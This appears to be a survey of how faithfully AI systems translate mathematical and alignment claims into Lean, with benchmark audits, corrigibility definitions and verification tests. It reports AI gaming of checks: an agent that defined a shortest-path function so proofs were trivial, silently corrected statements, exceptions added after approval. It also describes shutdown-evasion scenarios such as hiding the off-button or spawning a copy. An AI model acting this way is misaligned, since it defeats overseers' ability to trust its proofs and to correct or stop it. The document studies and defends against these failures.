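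Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet, however, lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of error can therefore produce a plausible overall score even though many individual results are meaningless.

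The audits of miniF2F and ProofNet and the automatic checks measured the following:

| Audit | Sample | Method | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | 488 miniF2F problems | Lean experts | any discrepancy, including simplification | more than half |
| *ReForm* | miniF2F and ProofNet | experts | semantic error in the Lean statement | 16.4% and 38.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | miniF2F test problems proved by one system | automatic similarity score | low similarity | 15.2% |
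| *Ground False* | 367 ProofNet statements | Lean, AI judge and people | false or otherwise unfaithful | 56% |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 10,318 entries, with repeats | automatic checkers | certified defect | 398 findings |

### False claims as input

Nearly all benchmark problems are true statements, so these audits provide little evidence about how a translator handles a false claim. An alignment claim may well be false, and its author may be using Lean to find out. FaithformBench, the source of the term "silent correction", directly tests how translators handle false claims.

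Cornish and colleagues started from 1,179 worked solutions that human experts had marked error-free, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. They split the solutions into 12,784 steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on. GPT-5.2 then altered every step to make it false but plausible. Three AI models judged 97.8% of the alterations successful, and people who checked a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts 95.9% of the time.

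Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step into Lean. A separate prover then tried to prove each translation and also to prove its negation. With N = 12,784, the two main rates are:

```
silent correction = (altered steps whose translation the prover proved) / N
error induction   = (valid steps whose translation the prover refuted) / N
```

Both are close to lower bounds, because the prover leaves some statements undecided and those count as neither. The method also misses any translation that changes the meaning but keeps the truth value.

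Four of the eight systems, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, were small models trained specially for translation. All four had high rates of silent correction and relatively low rates of error induction. Goedel had the lowest rate of error induction overall, but also the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Someone who tested these models only on true statements would have chosen Goedel, even though it was the worst of the four at preserving mistakes.

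Cornish and colleagues repeated the test with cruder alterations, in which a fixed rule changes a number or a sign. On the harder sets, the share of false steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points. They suggest that the model notices and repairs crude errors more easily. The rule also sometimes leaves a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which could explain part of the rise.

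The other four systems were the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus. They silently corrected mistakes much less often, and Claude and Gemini did better overall than every specialised model. The general-purpose models are far larger. Their instructions also told them not to correct mistakes and included examples of false statements translated as written, so the comparison does not show how they behave without these instructions.

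Even with that warning, the models sometimes produced worthless theorems. One altered step said that a customer's change equals the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 used this equation as both a hypothesis and the conclusion, which makes the theorem circular, like the off-button theorem that assumed Compliant(s). Another step gave the length of a line segment as 12 when it should have been 13, and GPT-5.2 translated it as 12 = 12. Qwen Plus received the false claim that 1/(n² + 5n + 4) equals 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) and declared n to be a natural number. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so both sides are 0 and the claim is provable. FaithformBench counts all three as silent corrections, although none of the translations contains the right answer.

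### How accurate AI translation is now

AI translation into Lean was poor until recently. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) includes 3,752 human-labeled AI translations, of which 1,142 (30%) are faithful.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well newer models translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. Its main test accepts a translation if it compiles and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rate its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. The test's verdict matched that of most of the three human reviewers in 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases. On a single attempt, general models such as GPT-5.2 passed on 20 to 27% of the statements, and specialised translation models passed on 10 to 14%.

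Zhang and colleagues also built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, run Lean and revise its work. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted them for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors made up most of the difference, 23.8 percentage points. In one, a theorem about when an analytic function has a logarithm lost part of its condition on loops. Lean's feedback produced most of the agent's gain in compiling statements, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness test.

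GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of the statements that each of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced on a single attempt, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected a combined 54 translations from the two models that had compiled. A further review classed only four of those as translation errors and attributed most of the others to the judge.

That is about 1% of the roughly 430 translations that compiled, which is probably too low. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the review, so Claude was partly grading its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review against human labels. They also used Lean to prove that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent. The review covered only translations that the judges had rejected. In earlier checks on weaker systems, people disagreed with about 4% of the translations that the judges had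 accepted. If that rate carried over, the total would be near 5%. It should be lower for models that make fewer errors, because the judges have fewer to miss, so a few percent is a reasonable estimate for textbook theorems.

Competition problems add a difficulty because many of them ask a question instead of making a claim. A model that translates "find x" into a theorem without knowing the answer often guesses one and writes it into the statement. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, tested translation on 300 competition problems, almost all of them questions. A plain translator wrote in a guessed answer 70.9% of the time. Their own system, which receives Lean's error messages and an AI critique of the meaning, did so 2.7% of the time. By an AI judge's count, it translated 50.3% of the problems faithfully on one attempt and 73.3% when any of four attempts could count, though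 a user would still have to work out which of the four was right. On 175 IMO problems that had no Lean version, the four-attempt figure was 87.4%.

Hirtz and colleagues avoid guessing by asking for a proof that an answer exists, but this can make a theorem trivial. Suppose a researcher asks for the exact conditions under which an agent accepts correction, and the translator writes "there is a condition C such that the agent accepts correction if and only if C holds". A prover can prove this by choosing C to be "the agent accepts correction".

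All of these figures are for statements, and the faithfulness of proofs is harder to measure. *AIProver* compares 39 systems but does not score whether a Lean proof follows the original argument, because no reliable check exists yet.

### From benchmark problems to alignment claims

People wrote the Lean statements in the original miniF2F and ProofNet, some of them years ago and for an older version of Lean. The error rates in these benchmarks show that people who know Lean get statements wrong even when the mathematics is elementary, but those rates don't predict how often a current AI will make such mistakes. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are a better guide to that, and they suggest that a good model usually translates a clearly worded theorem correctly when Mathlib already has the concepts.

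A statement about alignment rarely has that advantage. To formalize a textbook theorem about compact sets, the translator has to find Mathlib's definition of compactness and use it properly, but for a claim about corrigible agents it has to write the definition of corrigibility itself, and usually also define the agent, its environment and what counts as a correction. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks translate statements one at a time, whereas a research project needs statements and definitions that fit a paper.

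More definitions also mean more chances for error. If a theorem depends on 30 new definitions and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for definitions in alignment.

If a Lean version of a textbook theorem turns out to be false, the translation is almost certainly wrong, because the theorem is already known to be true. A new alignment claim may itself be false, so the error could be in either the claim or the translation. If the model silently corrects the claim while translating it, nobody is warned that the original was wrong.

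Ordinary English is another source of errors, and some evidence for this comes from outside mathematics. Brunello et al. (2026) inspected two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, that pair English sentences with formulas of first-order logic. They judged about 39% of the formulas in their FOLIO sample and 36% in their MALLS sample to be incorrect, and found that 16.4% of the FOLIO sentences and 48% of the MALLS sentences were ambiguous. A translator can follow one reading of an ambiguous sentence exactly and still miss what its author meant.

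## Settling what the informal claim means before translating it

A translation can be wrong only if the original has a definite meaning. Suppose a designer claims that an agent is corrigible, roughly that it accepts correction, but has not decided whether a corrigible agent may lie. A formal statement that permits lying is then neither faithful nor unfaithful to the claim. If the designer doesn't decide, the translator will, often without noticing.

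### One integral sign, several integrals

Even familiar notation, such as the integral of f from a to b, leaves such decisions open. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six formal objects that the integral sign can stand for. They include the Riemann integral, which adds up thin vertical strips under a curve, and the Lebesgue integral, which adds up thin horizontal layers. With a variable upper limit, the integral is a function instead of a number.

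For a continuous function on a closed interval, the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals agree. Ma's example of a disagreement is the integral of sin x / x from 1 to infinity. The curve swings above and below zero in ever smaller waves. The integral from 1 to R approaches about 0.62 as R grows, so in this sense the integral to infinity exists. The Lebesgue integral exists only if the total area is finite when the waves below zero also count as positive, and here that area is infinite.

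Mathlib's main integral is a Lebesgue-type integral, and it returns 0 when the integral does not exist. If a translator writes this example in the most obvious way, the integral equals 0 in Lean, and Lean accepts a proof that it does.

Even when two formal versions differ only in form, the details matter. Ma gives three Lean versions of a theorem that identifies a certain group of symmetries with the eight-element quaternion group, and presents all three as reasonable. One of them is false as printed because it covers every way the quaternion group can act on the number field in question, including the trivial action, which moves nothing.

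### What would count as formalizing quantum field theory

Quantum field theory (QFT) is the framework behind particle physics, and it has no agreed mathematical definition. Its simplest case is the free scalar field, whose particles do not interact. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used AI coding assistants to write a Lean proof that this field, in four dimensions, satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. These axioms define a quantum field theory as a probability measure on a space of generalized functions, with five further properties such as symmetry under rotations.

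Other definitions start from operators on a Hilbert space, from algebras of observable quantities, or from correlation functions. Douglas and colleagues chose the Glimm–Jaffe version mainly because Mathlib covers probability and measure theory well and lacks much of what the other definitions need. That is a sensible way to pick a first project, but it isn't a physical reason to prefer this definition.

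Woit (2026), in *Formalization of QFT?*, objected that the definition is too narrow because it fits real scalar fields but not the gauge and spinor fields of fundamental physics. He added that nobody had doubted the theorem. In the comments, the physicist Erhard Seiler agreed that these axioms are much more restrictive than the alternatives. Douglas and colleagues, however, say that a probability measure can describe pure Yang–Mills theory, which is a gauge theory. Another commenter defended the project because it produced a checked proof of Minlos' theorem, which is useful for constructing measures whichever axioms one prefers.

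The Lean code supports the claim that the free scalar field satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, and the dispute is not about an error in it. These axioms are stricter than the older Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, which concern correlation functions, so using them makes this theorem stronger. They would make a theorem that begins "every quantum field theory" weaker, because it would leave out many of the theories physicists care about. The paper's title suggests a much larger claim than either, that someone has formalized quantum field theory.

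A further step, the reconstruction theorem, leads from these axioms back to a theory in ordinary space and time. In a May 2026 seminar abstract, Douglas still listed its formalization as work in progress.

The name of the axioms was also disputed. Douglas (2026) called them "Osterwalder–Schrader" when he announced the project to Lean users in *Formalization of quantum field theory*. Yoh Tanimoto, who works on related formalizations, asked for the name "Glimm–Jaffe" to distinguish the two sets of axioms. The title of the later conference version, *Formalization of QFT: Osterwalder–Schrader Axioms for the Free Field in Lean 4*, describes the theorem more exactly but keeps the original name.

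The Lean axioms also differ from those in Glimm and Jaffe's book. For example, the book's last axiom concerns time averages of every integrable function, while the Lean version covers a smaller class of functions but requires a stronger kind of convergence. Douglas and colleagues explain in prose why the Lean version implies the book's. Anyone who relies on the book's axioms has to check that explanation as well as the code.

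### Corrigibility in prose and in a formal definition

Alignment vocabulary has a similar problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four criteria from that paper: a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

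The 2015 paper then analyses a narrower problem about a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and should pass this behaviour on to any systems it builds. Soares and colleagues call this a "simple problem in corrigibility" and report that no proposal had yet fully solved it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the narrower list, together with competent pursuit of the agent's ordinary goal, as the definition of corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) measures its own proposal against the same five points. Nayebi's formal version is a game with several rounds. In each round the assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if, until shutdown, it meets four conditions:

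- If either party chooses "off", the system shuts down permanently.
- No move disables, hides or presses the off-switch, or makes the expected loss of human control greater than doing nothing would.
- Every sub-agent that the assistant creates meets the same conditions.
- Within these limits, the assistant does its task as well as possible.

The shutdown condition excludes no assistant, because the rules of the game already end play when either party chooses "off". An assistant can escape shutdown only by acting before the person can reply, and it is unclear whether the definition forbids this. Acting without waiting means disabling the off-switch in the one-round version of the game, but in the version with several rounds it is just an action in the environment. If the one-round meaning carries over, a corrigible assistant never acts without asking first. If it doesn't, an assistant that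 never asks can still count as corrigible, provided that its designers rate each of its actions as no riskier than doing nothing.

Thorstad's own version requires only that, in specified circumstances, the agent shuts down on request, doesn't try to prevent requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad deliberately lets an agent encourage its own shutdown, since that could be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The following table compares the definitions on four kinds of behaviour.

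| Behaviour | Broad 2015 criteria | Nayebi's definition | Thorstad's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies to its programmers about matters unrelated to shutdown | forbid | permits | permits |
| leaves a broken off-switch broken | forbid | permits | permits |
| presses its own off-switch to prevent a disaster | permit | forbids | permits |
| builds a successor that ignores the off-switch | forbid | forbids | permits |

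In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility in yet another way, as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A theorem that "the agent is corrigible" may therefore be about any of several properties.

To get the behaviour he defines, Nayebi gives the assistant five separate utilities instead of one: for waiting for approval, for leaving the off-switch as it is, for telling the truth, for avoiding side effects and for doing the task. The weights are meant to ensure that the assistant never sacrifices a safety utility for the task. Truthfulness thus returns in the construction, although the definition omits it. Repair does not. The utility for the off-switch is:

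```
U₂ = −| P(switch works) before the move − P(switch works) after it |
```

The absolute value penalizes change in either direction, so the assistant gets the same penalty for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one, whereas the 2015 criteria favor repair.

One objection to this scheme is that it has no rule against killing everyone, even though people must be alive to correct the assistant. The paper's author replied that the side-effects utility penalizes changes in how well the assistant could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, and that human survival can be one of those goals. A further objection was that this utility ranks only fourth. He answered that killing everyone would remove so many future options at once that the penalty would still prevent it.

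The reply shows that designers can add the rule, but the theorem does not require them to. The proof works for any choice of auxiliary goals, including one that leaves out human survival. If designers do add the rule, the absolute value is again a problem, because an action that makes people's survival more likely also counts as a side effect.

Another objection is that, under strict priorities, an agent that predicts an uncertain future will almost always find some tiny difference in how two actions serve its top-ranked goal, so it may never consider the goals below. The author replies that the four safety utilities are evaluated one step at a time and only the task utility requires long forecasts.

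That answers the objection for an agent that really does judge safety one step at a time. But the theorem for several rounds is about an assistant that adds up all five utilities over time, and its conditions require this assistant to care very little about the future. Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights in decreasing order, B a bound on the task utility, and γ the discount factor, the value of the next round relative to the present one. One condition implies:

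```
α₄ > (2γ / (1 − γ)) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅)
```

The sum in brackets is greater than 4α₄, so γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means γ must be less than 1/9. Each round must count for less than a ninth as much as the one before. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values of γ above 0.9.

Nayebi also proves that, in the one-round game, a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good on average, and an assistant that does good can fail to be corrigible. Readers who take "corrigible" to mean "safe" would miss this, although the paper states it openly.

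### Writing the claim down first

Whoever makes a claim can prevent much of this confusion by writing four short lists before anyone translates the claim. Here they are for the claim that an agent halts within five steps when the operator presses the off-button.

1. **Intended readings.** Does "halts" mean that the agent stays off, or may it restart? Does an accidental press count? The author picks one answer to each question and records the rejected ones, since a translator might choose them.
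2. **Cases the claim must cover.** The operator presses the button during a software update, or while a sub-agent is running. If the formal statement has nothing to say about these cases, it is too weak.
3. **Cases the claim must exclude.** One agent halts on time but first starts a copy of itself elsewhere. Another hides the button, so that no press ever occurs. If the formal statement is true of either agent, the author has to change the statement or admit that the claim was narrower than it sounded.
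4. **Consequences the claim should have.** An agent that halts within five steps also halts within six. A translation that requires the agent to halt at exactly the fifth step fails this test.

Ma's lecture notes give a ten-point checklist for the mathematical details, including the type of each object, the order of quantifiers, conditions left unstated by convention, and edge cases such as zero and the empty set. The checklist works well for textbook theorems, but for alignment claims the cases to exclude probably matter more, because a word like "corrigible" has no standard definition.

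The author should write the lists before seeing the formal statement, because afterwards it is tempting to read the claim in whatever way makes the translation correct. The lists won't remove every ambiguity, but they give a reviewer something definite to compare with the code.

### Is resolving ambiguity impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues base their result about the hardness of resolving ambiguity on an imaginary textbook passage with a hidden assumption. The textbook's author lists polynomials with integer coefficients, picks one of them, p, and defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that in that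 case the passage has no faithful translation.

Lean may not reveal the problem. Mathlib's operation for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity. The same convention could spoil a shutdown claim:

```
stopTime := the least n such that the agent has halted n steps after the press
claim:      stopTime ≤ 5
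```

An agent that never halts has a stopTime of 0, so it satisfies the claim. We can avoid this error by stating instead that there is an n ≤ 5 such that the agent has halted n steps after the press.

Deciding whether N exists means answering a question of the form "is there an n such that, for all x₁, …, xₖ, the polynomial is not zero?" Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no program can answer this for every polynomial, even if it could consult a perfect solution to the halting problem. They also build definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for all". Each extra alternation moves the question one level up the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of such problems. A translator that was always right, for definitions of any complexity, would have to solve problems at every level.

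This is a worst-case result about a translator that is not allowed to answer "I don't know". Theorem proving is impossible in the same sense, because no program can decide every statement of arithmetic, but people and AI systems still prove many theorems.

A translator can also leave open the hard question of whether N exists by writing "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" and telling the author that it added a condition. This may not count as a translation under a strict definition of faithfulness, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

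The ambiguity in alignment claims also differs from the question of whether N exists, which has a correct answer even if no general method finds it. Unlimited computing power could not settle whether a corrigible agent must repair its own off-switch, because that question has no correct answer until whoever makes the claim chooses one.

### Faithful statements and faithful proofs

Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in it. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof differs from the written one, and they describe two mismatches in detail.

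One difference between the written and Lean versions is in a lemma that bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m. The written version uses derivatives of another function up to order m + 4, but the Lean version needs order m + 5, so it is slightly weaker. The other difference is in an estimate that helps to show that two solutions are equal. The Lean version contains an extra quantity, and its proof uses a fact that is easier to prove from scratch than the theorem the written proof cites.

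The comparison supports Bastounis and colleagues' claim that the proofs differ, but the differences do not put the theorem in doubt. The Lean lemma applies to functions that have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative excludes none of them. They write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

Such a difference can be harmless. In one of their simpler examples, they gave a chatbot a correct proof that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. Their proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The chatbot's Lean proof, which is also correct, skipped this step and used the fact that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

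A checked proof of a faithful statement establishes the theorem, even if it differs from the written proof, but the difference matters for other purposes. The Lean version doesn't support citing the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, and someone who wants to learn why the theorem is true may study a written argument that nobody has checked. Engineers who reuse one step of a safety proof for a different agent would need Lean's version of that step.

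OpenAI describes its code as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. The two mismatches contradict this description if "results" includes every lemma, but not if it means only the main theorems, so here too the meaning of the informal claim needs to be settled first.

Unfaithful statements do far more damage, and Bastounis and colleagues also give an example of these. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalized. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

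For Navier–Stokes, the statement to examine is the main theorem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published write-up narrows the claim OpenAI first announced. Anyone who knows the result from the announcement should read the formal statement before repeating the claim.

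## Tests a machine can run on a statement

Before reading a formal statement closely, a reviewer can test it with Lean and an AI prover. Several of these tests apply the statement to a particular agent, so it helps to write the alignment claim as a property that any agent may have or lack. The reviewer can then apply the same code to the real agent, to an obedient toy agent and to one that ignores the off-button. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the 2,705 specifications in its benchmark, which covers 43 software projects.

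### Trying to refute the statement

The cheapest start is to ask a prover for a proof of the negation. If the statement is "for every state s, H(s) implies C(s)", the negation is:

```
∃ s, H(s) ∧ ¬C(s)
```

A proof of the statement's negation shows that the statement is false. If the informal claim is new, the counterexample state s usually shows where the fault lies. If the designers meant to exclude s, the translation has lost a hypothesis. If the real agent can reach s, the claim itself is false.

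Even a well-known theorem can be false as written. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes AI audits of 50 Lean statements that people had written and reviewed. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. For seven other statements, the published theorem was false because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

It is easy to write the wrong negation by keeping "for every s" and reversing only the conclusion:

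```
∀ s, H(s) → ¬C(s)
```

If no state satisfies H, both the original statement and the version with its conclusion negated are provable. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a Lean problem about four different primes in which the hypotheses force the sum to be 17, but the conclusion is that the sum is 190. The system proved that the sum is not 190 under the hypotheses. To show that the statement is false, it would also need four primes that meet the hypotheses, since otherwise the statement is vacuously true. False and vacuous statements are both faulty translations, but they need different repairs.

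A direct search can find a refutation that a prover misses. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. For an alignment claim, the small cases can be agents with few states. Suppose an agent has three states, one of them initial. In each state the operator either presses the button or doesn't, the agent either has halted or hasn't, and at least one state can come next. There are 21,952 such agents, and a computer can evaluate the off-button claim on all of them. The deadline k should also be small, say 1, because a three-state agent that is certain to halt after a press does so within two steps. With k = 5, the search would never test the deadline.

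Evaluating a definition on test inputs can mislead, because Lean lets an author attach separate code to the definition for the computer to run. While Ye and colleagues were developing their benchmark, an AI agent defined a shortest-path function as whatever answer the specification counts as correct, which made the proofs trivial. It then attached a real algorithm, whose output matched the reference program on 20,440 test graphs. The tests therefore checked the attached algorithm, not the definition used in the theorems. A reviewer can avoid this problem by having Lean's kernel evaluate the definition.

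Refutation finds errors that human reviewers miss. After people had reviewed every specification in their benchmark, Ye and colleagues had two AI agents look for proofs that a specification was false, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with another. The agents found 38 defective specifications, about 1.4% of the total. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 30, with 25 in common. If the searches had been independent, this overlap would suggest about 40 such defects in all (33 × 30 / 25). But both agents probably found the easy cases, and 16 of the defects come from one project, so the true number could be higher. The estimate also leaves out every error that makes a specification too weak, because such a specification can be true.

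An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* gave a less favorable result. It found 14 unfaithful statements, of which four were unprovable, three were weaker than intended, and seven had changed meaning without becoming easier. AlphaProof had worked on all 100 in repeated runs without disproving any, including the four unprovable ones, which were the only realistic targets for a disproof.

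Repeated failure to prove a statement is a good reason to try refuting it. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that an AI missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. In one, a rectangle's area served as an upper bound for the area under a curve, but this bound can fail if the curve rises and falls. The AI kept failing to prove these statements and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

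### Checking that the statement has content

A vacuous statement is true, so nobody can refute it. To rule out vacuity, the reviewer constructs an object and has Lean confirm that it satisfies all the hypotheses. For the off-button claim, the object is an agent with a reachable state in which the operator presses the button. If Lean instead accepts a proof that no such state exists, the statement is vacuous. The automatic check by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses with a few simple tactics. It can miss a subtler contradiction, whereas one concrete example proves that the hypotheses are consistent.

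The example must satisfy all the hypotheses at once. Ye and colleagues had two specifications for a program that decodes Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text. One required the program to recognize "=" as padding. The other required it to reject every character with a code between those of "9" and "A", which includes "=". A program could satisfy either specification, but not both. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, and GPT-5.5 exposed it with a very short proof.

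Every new definition needs a similar test, with one object that satisfies it and one that doesn't. *Formal Conjectures* has 2,144 small test statements, many of which check definitions this way. The earlier definition HasOddCoeffs would have failed at once, because no polynomial satisfied it.

Testing a definition only on trivial examples can miss errors. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a group to have polynomial growth if it has a finite set of generators and constants C and d such that, for every natural number n, at most C·nᵈ elements are products of n or fewer generators. For n = 0 there is one such element, the identity, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. So d had to be 0, which limits the group to at most C elements, and only finite groups satisfied the definition. Checking the group with one element would not reveal the error, because that group satisfies the definition. Checking the integers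 would, because they are a standard example of polynomial growth and do not satisfy it. Likewise, an agent that has halted from the start is a poor test of a definition of obedience.

In a large project, it may be unclear which definitions to test. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds the definitions a theorem's meaning depends on and leaves out anything used only in its proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this cut 227 items to 14. The tool treats Mathlib's own definitions as correct.

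### Consequences and unneeded hypotheses

A statement can be true and have satisfiable hypotheses but still be too weak. To test for this, the reviewer uses the lists that the author wrote before translation. For each consequence the claim should have, the reviewer asks the prover to derive it from the formal statement. For each agent the claim should exclude, the reviewer asks for a proof that the statement is false of that agent. A failed attempt may only mean that the prover is weak. But if Lean accepts a proof that the statement holds for an agent that ignores the button, the statement is wrong.

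Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced an error of this kind into a formal statement of the Goldbach conjecture, which in the form used is that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation with the condition that the sum of the primes minus the even number is 0. Lean's natural-number subtraction returns 0 when the result would be negative, so the two primes only had to add up to no more than the even number, and 3 and 3 always worked. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version is true.

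Simple arithmetic exposed the error. For the target 20, the proof supplies 3 and 3, which add to 6. Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets, and the pair added to the target in only one case. Running the proof through more kernels would not have exposed the error, since they would all have checked the same statement. Because the error was deliberate, the experiment is no evidence of how often AI systems make such mistakes.

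A reviewer can also find a weak statement by deleting one hypothesis at a time and rerunning the proof. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't need that hypothesis. Sometimes this is because the theorem is true more generally, as with the exercise that omitted the word "finite-dimensional". But in the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, the reviewer can delete both continuity and compactness, which suggests that the conclusion has become trivial. In the off-button theorem that assumes Compliant(s), the proof still compiles without Reachable(s) because Compliant(s) already contains the conclusion.

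If the proof fails without the hypothesis, it depends on that hypothesis, although another proof might not. The reviewer should then check that the claim's author agreed to the hypothesis. This would reveal the silent exception for software updates.

The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124, a question in number theory, contained an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the AI prover Aristotle solved the problem without using this hypothesis, so it did no harm. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the proof exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, so the statement was still not faithful.

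### Axioms and the comparator

The remaining checks mostly concern the proof, but they also protect the statement from changes. The Lean Language Reference lists them from weakest to strongest. Blue check marks in the editor mean the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem, but they appear even if an earlier result that the proof relies on is unfinished. Listing the axioms exposes unfinished results and any axiom an author has added. lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that inserted a theorem unchecked.

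Adding an axiom can be legitimate. Lean's documentation recommends axioms for exploring the consequences of an idea before spending time on a proof. But if the file declares as an axiom that the agent always obeys the button, the off-button theorem establishes nothing about the agent.

The strongest check, the comparator, is meant for proofs whose author may be trying to mislead. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. A trusted person first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem and its definitions with a placeholder instead of a proof. The AI submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the program then does the following:

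1. It builds each file in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
2. It checks that the theorem is the same in both files, together with every definition the theorem uses.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the solution through the kernel, and through further kernels if the user wants them.

An AI that adds a hypothesis, narrows the definition of Reachable, or changes the meaning of a symbol after a person has approved the statement will fail at step 2. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's notation is flexible enough for a statement to look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something else. The comparator catches this in the solution file but not in the challenge file. If the same AI wrote both files and nobody reviewed the challenge file, the comparator confirms only that the AI proved the statement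 it wrote.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and these are easy to cheat. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X, where the solver should define X as "true" or "false". A solver can instead define X as the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof immediate.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested the comparator against SafeVerify, an older tool for the same job, on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI had translated into Lean. SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of them. The comparator rejected five of these solutions, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two more that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check. Adamczewski still thinks some of the conjectures are probably misformalized. Solvers could prove either a conjecture or its negation,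 so a disproof that passes both tools may refute only the Lean version.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result will pass the comparator despite a flaw that takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to find. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

### Which test catches which error

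The table shows the tests applied to the wrong versions of the off-button claim, with k = 5, and to the theorem that depends on an added axiom.

| Error | Test that exposes it | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable(s) is missing | negation | the agent ignores the button in a state that never occurs |
| the theorem covers every k | small cases | the statement fails for k = 0 |
| each state has its own k | consequences | an agent that needs eight steps satisfies the statement |
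| Reachable means only the initial state | instance of the definition | no other state is reachable |
| the operator can never press the button | satisfying the hypotheses | no reachable state contains a press |
| Compliant(s) assumes the conclusion | hypothesis removal | the proof survives without Reachable(s) |
| the implication is reversed | consequences | an agent that never halts satisfies the statement |
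| subtraction of natural numbers | consequences | a halt at step 3 counts as obeying a press at step 10 |
| the AI adds an exception for updates | comparator | the statement differs from the approved one |
| an axiom asserts that the agent obeys | list of axioms | the proof depends on a nonstandard axiom |

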